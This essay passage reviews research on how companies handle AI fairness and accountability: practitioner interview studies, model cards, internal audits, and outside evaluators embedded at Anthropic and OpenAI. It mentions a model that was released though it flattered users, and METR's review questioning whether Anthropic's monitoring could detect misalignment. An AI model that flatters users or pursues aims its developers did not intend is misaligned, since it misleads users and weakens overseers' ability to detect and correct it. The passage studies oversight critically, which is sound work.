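Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners at ten companies and surveyed 267. Teams often learned of a bias from customers or the press after release. About half of the survey respondents said their team had found a fairness problem in a product, and most of the others suspected that their products had undetected problems. Many teams could not break results down by race or gender because they lacked that information about their users. Several years later, New York's auditors also lacked demographic data, even though a law supported their work.

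For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies to study how teams plan a disaggregated evaluation. The teams struggled to choose metrics, decide which groups to compare and find suitable data. They had little contact with people the systems might harm, and business priorities led them to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups. Pressure to launch in many places at once made it harder to choose groups, because the groups that matter differ between countries. A team can therefore publish a careful breakdown by group and still omit the people at greatest risk, as Amsterdam did when it tested for bias by nationality but not for bias against parents.

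Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), which is mainly about incentives. Interviewees said companies acted mostly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or a new regulation. Responsibility for preventing harm was often unclear, and companies judged staff and products by measures that gave people little reason to look for problems. Someone who delays a launch to run another test faces visible consequences, while the harm the test might have prevented is uncertain and would probably fall on strangers.

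The interviewees were all describing their own work. People who volunteer for an interview about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may be worse than they suggest. They may also exaggerate the obstacles, because it is easier to admit to a lack of time or data than to a lack of interest. The samples overrepresent large technology companies, and the interviews took place before most companies used language models. Still, OpenAI released its sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts, which fits the pattern the interviewees described.

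### Model cards and internal audits

Researchers have proposed documents and procedures to make such problems harder to ignore. The best-known document is the model card, introduced by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card should include the model's test results, its performance for different groups, its intended uses, and the uses its developers advise against. One of the paper's two worked examples was a card for Perspective's toxicity model.

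Model cards are now common, but there is little evidence that they stop bad deployments. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that developers were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations and test results than the section on training. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models then tended to rise. So a card may influence which model people choose, but it may not help them choose better, because a well-documented model could simply look more trustworthy. It is also unclear whether the written warnings that Wisconsin judges get with COMPAS scores lead to better decisions.

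A more demanding remedy is an internal audit before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditors who work for the company but not for the product team. The auditors first define the system's purpose and possible harms, then identify who is building it and whom it will affect. They collect documents, including model cards, and test the system, concentrating on the failures that would do the most damage. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan how to deal with the remaining risks.

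Internal auditors can see training data and design decisions that outsiders such as Buolamwini and Gebru had to guess at. But they work for the same company as the team they audit, and the paper acknowledges that a slow, methodical audit fits badly with the usual pace of AI development. It illustrates the procedure with an imaginary company, so it offers no evidence that a real one would delay a launch because of its auditors' findings.

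The cases where a test stopped a system suggest that the authority to stop it matters more than paperwork. Amsterdam's alderman had the power to end the Smart Check pilot, and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company had used it. These are only two cases, and both organisations had recently seen the damage a scandal could do.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could give the evaluators an insider's access while keeping them independent. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more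 limited rights to publish.

Five days later, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

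METR's review was more useful than the one Ernst & Young gave Facebook, because METR considered whether the evidence supported the conclusion as well as whether the conclusion was right. This matters because if the risk is low due to the models' limitations, the reassurance will no longer hold as they improve, even if Anthropic keeps running the same tests and getting the same results.

METR's review also covered examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to say so publicly, but an evaluator with weaker publication rights might not have been.

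*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's own arrangements, made in November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. It could also mean that the public learns of a problem only after the model is in use, when the findings can no longer inform the decision to release it.
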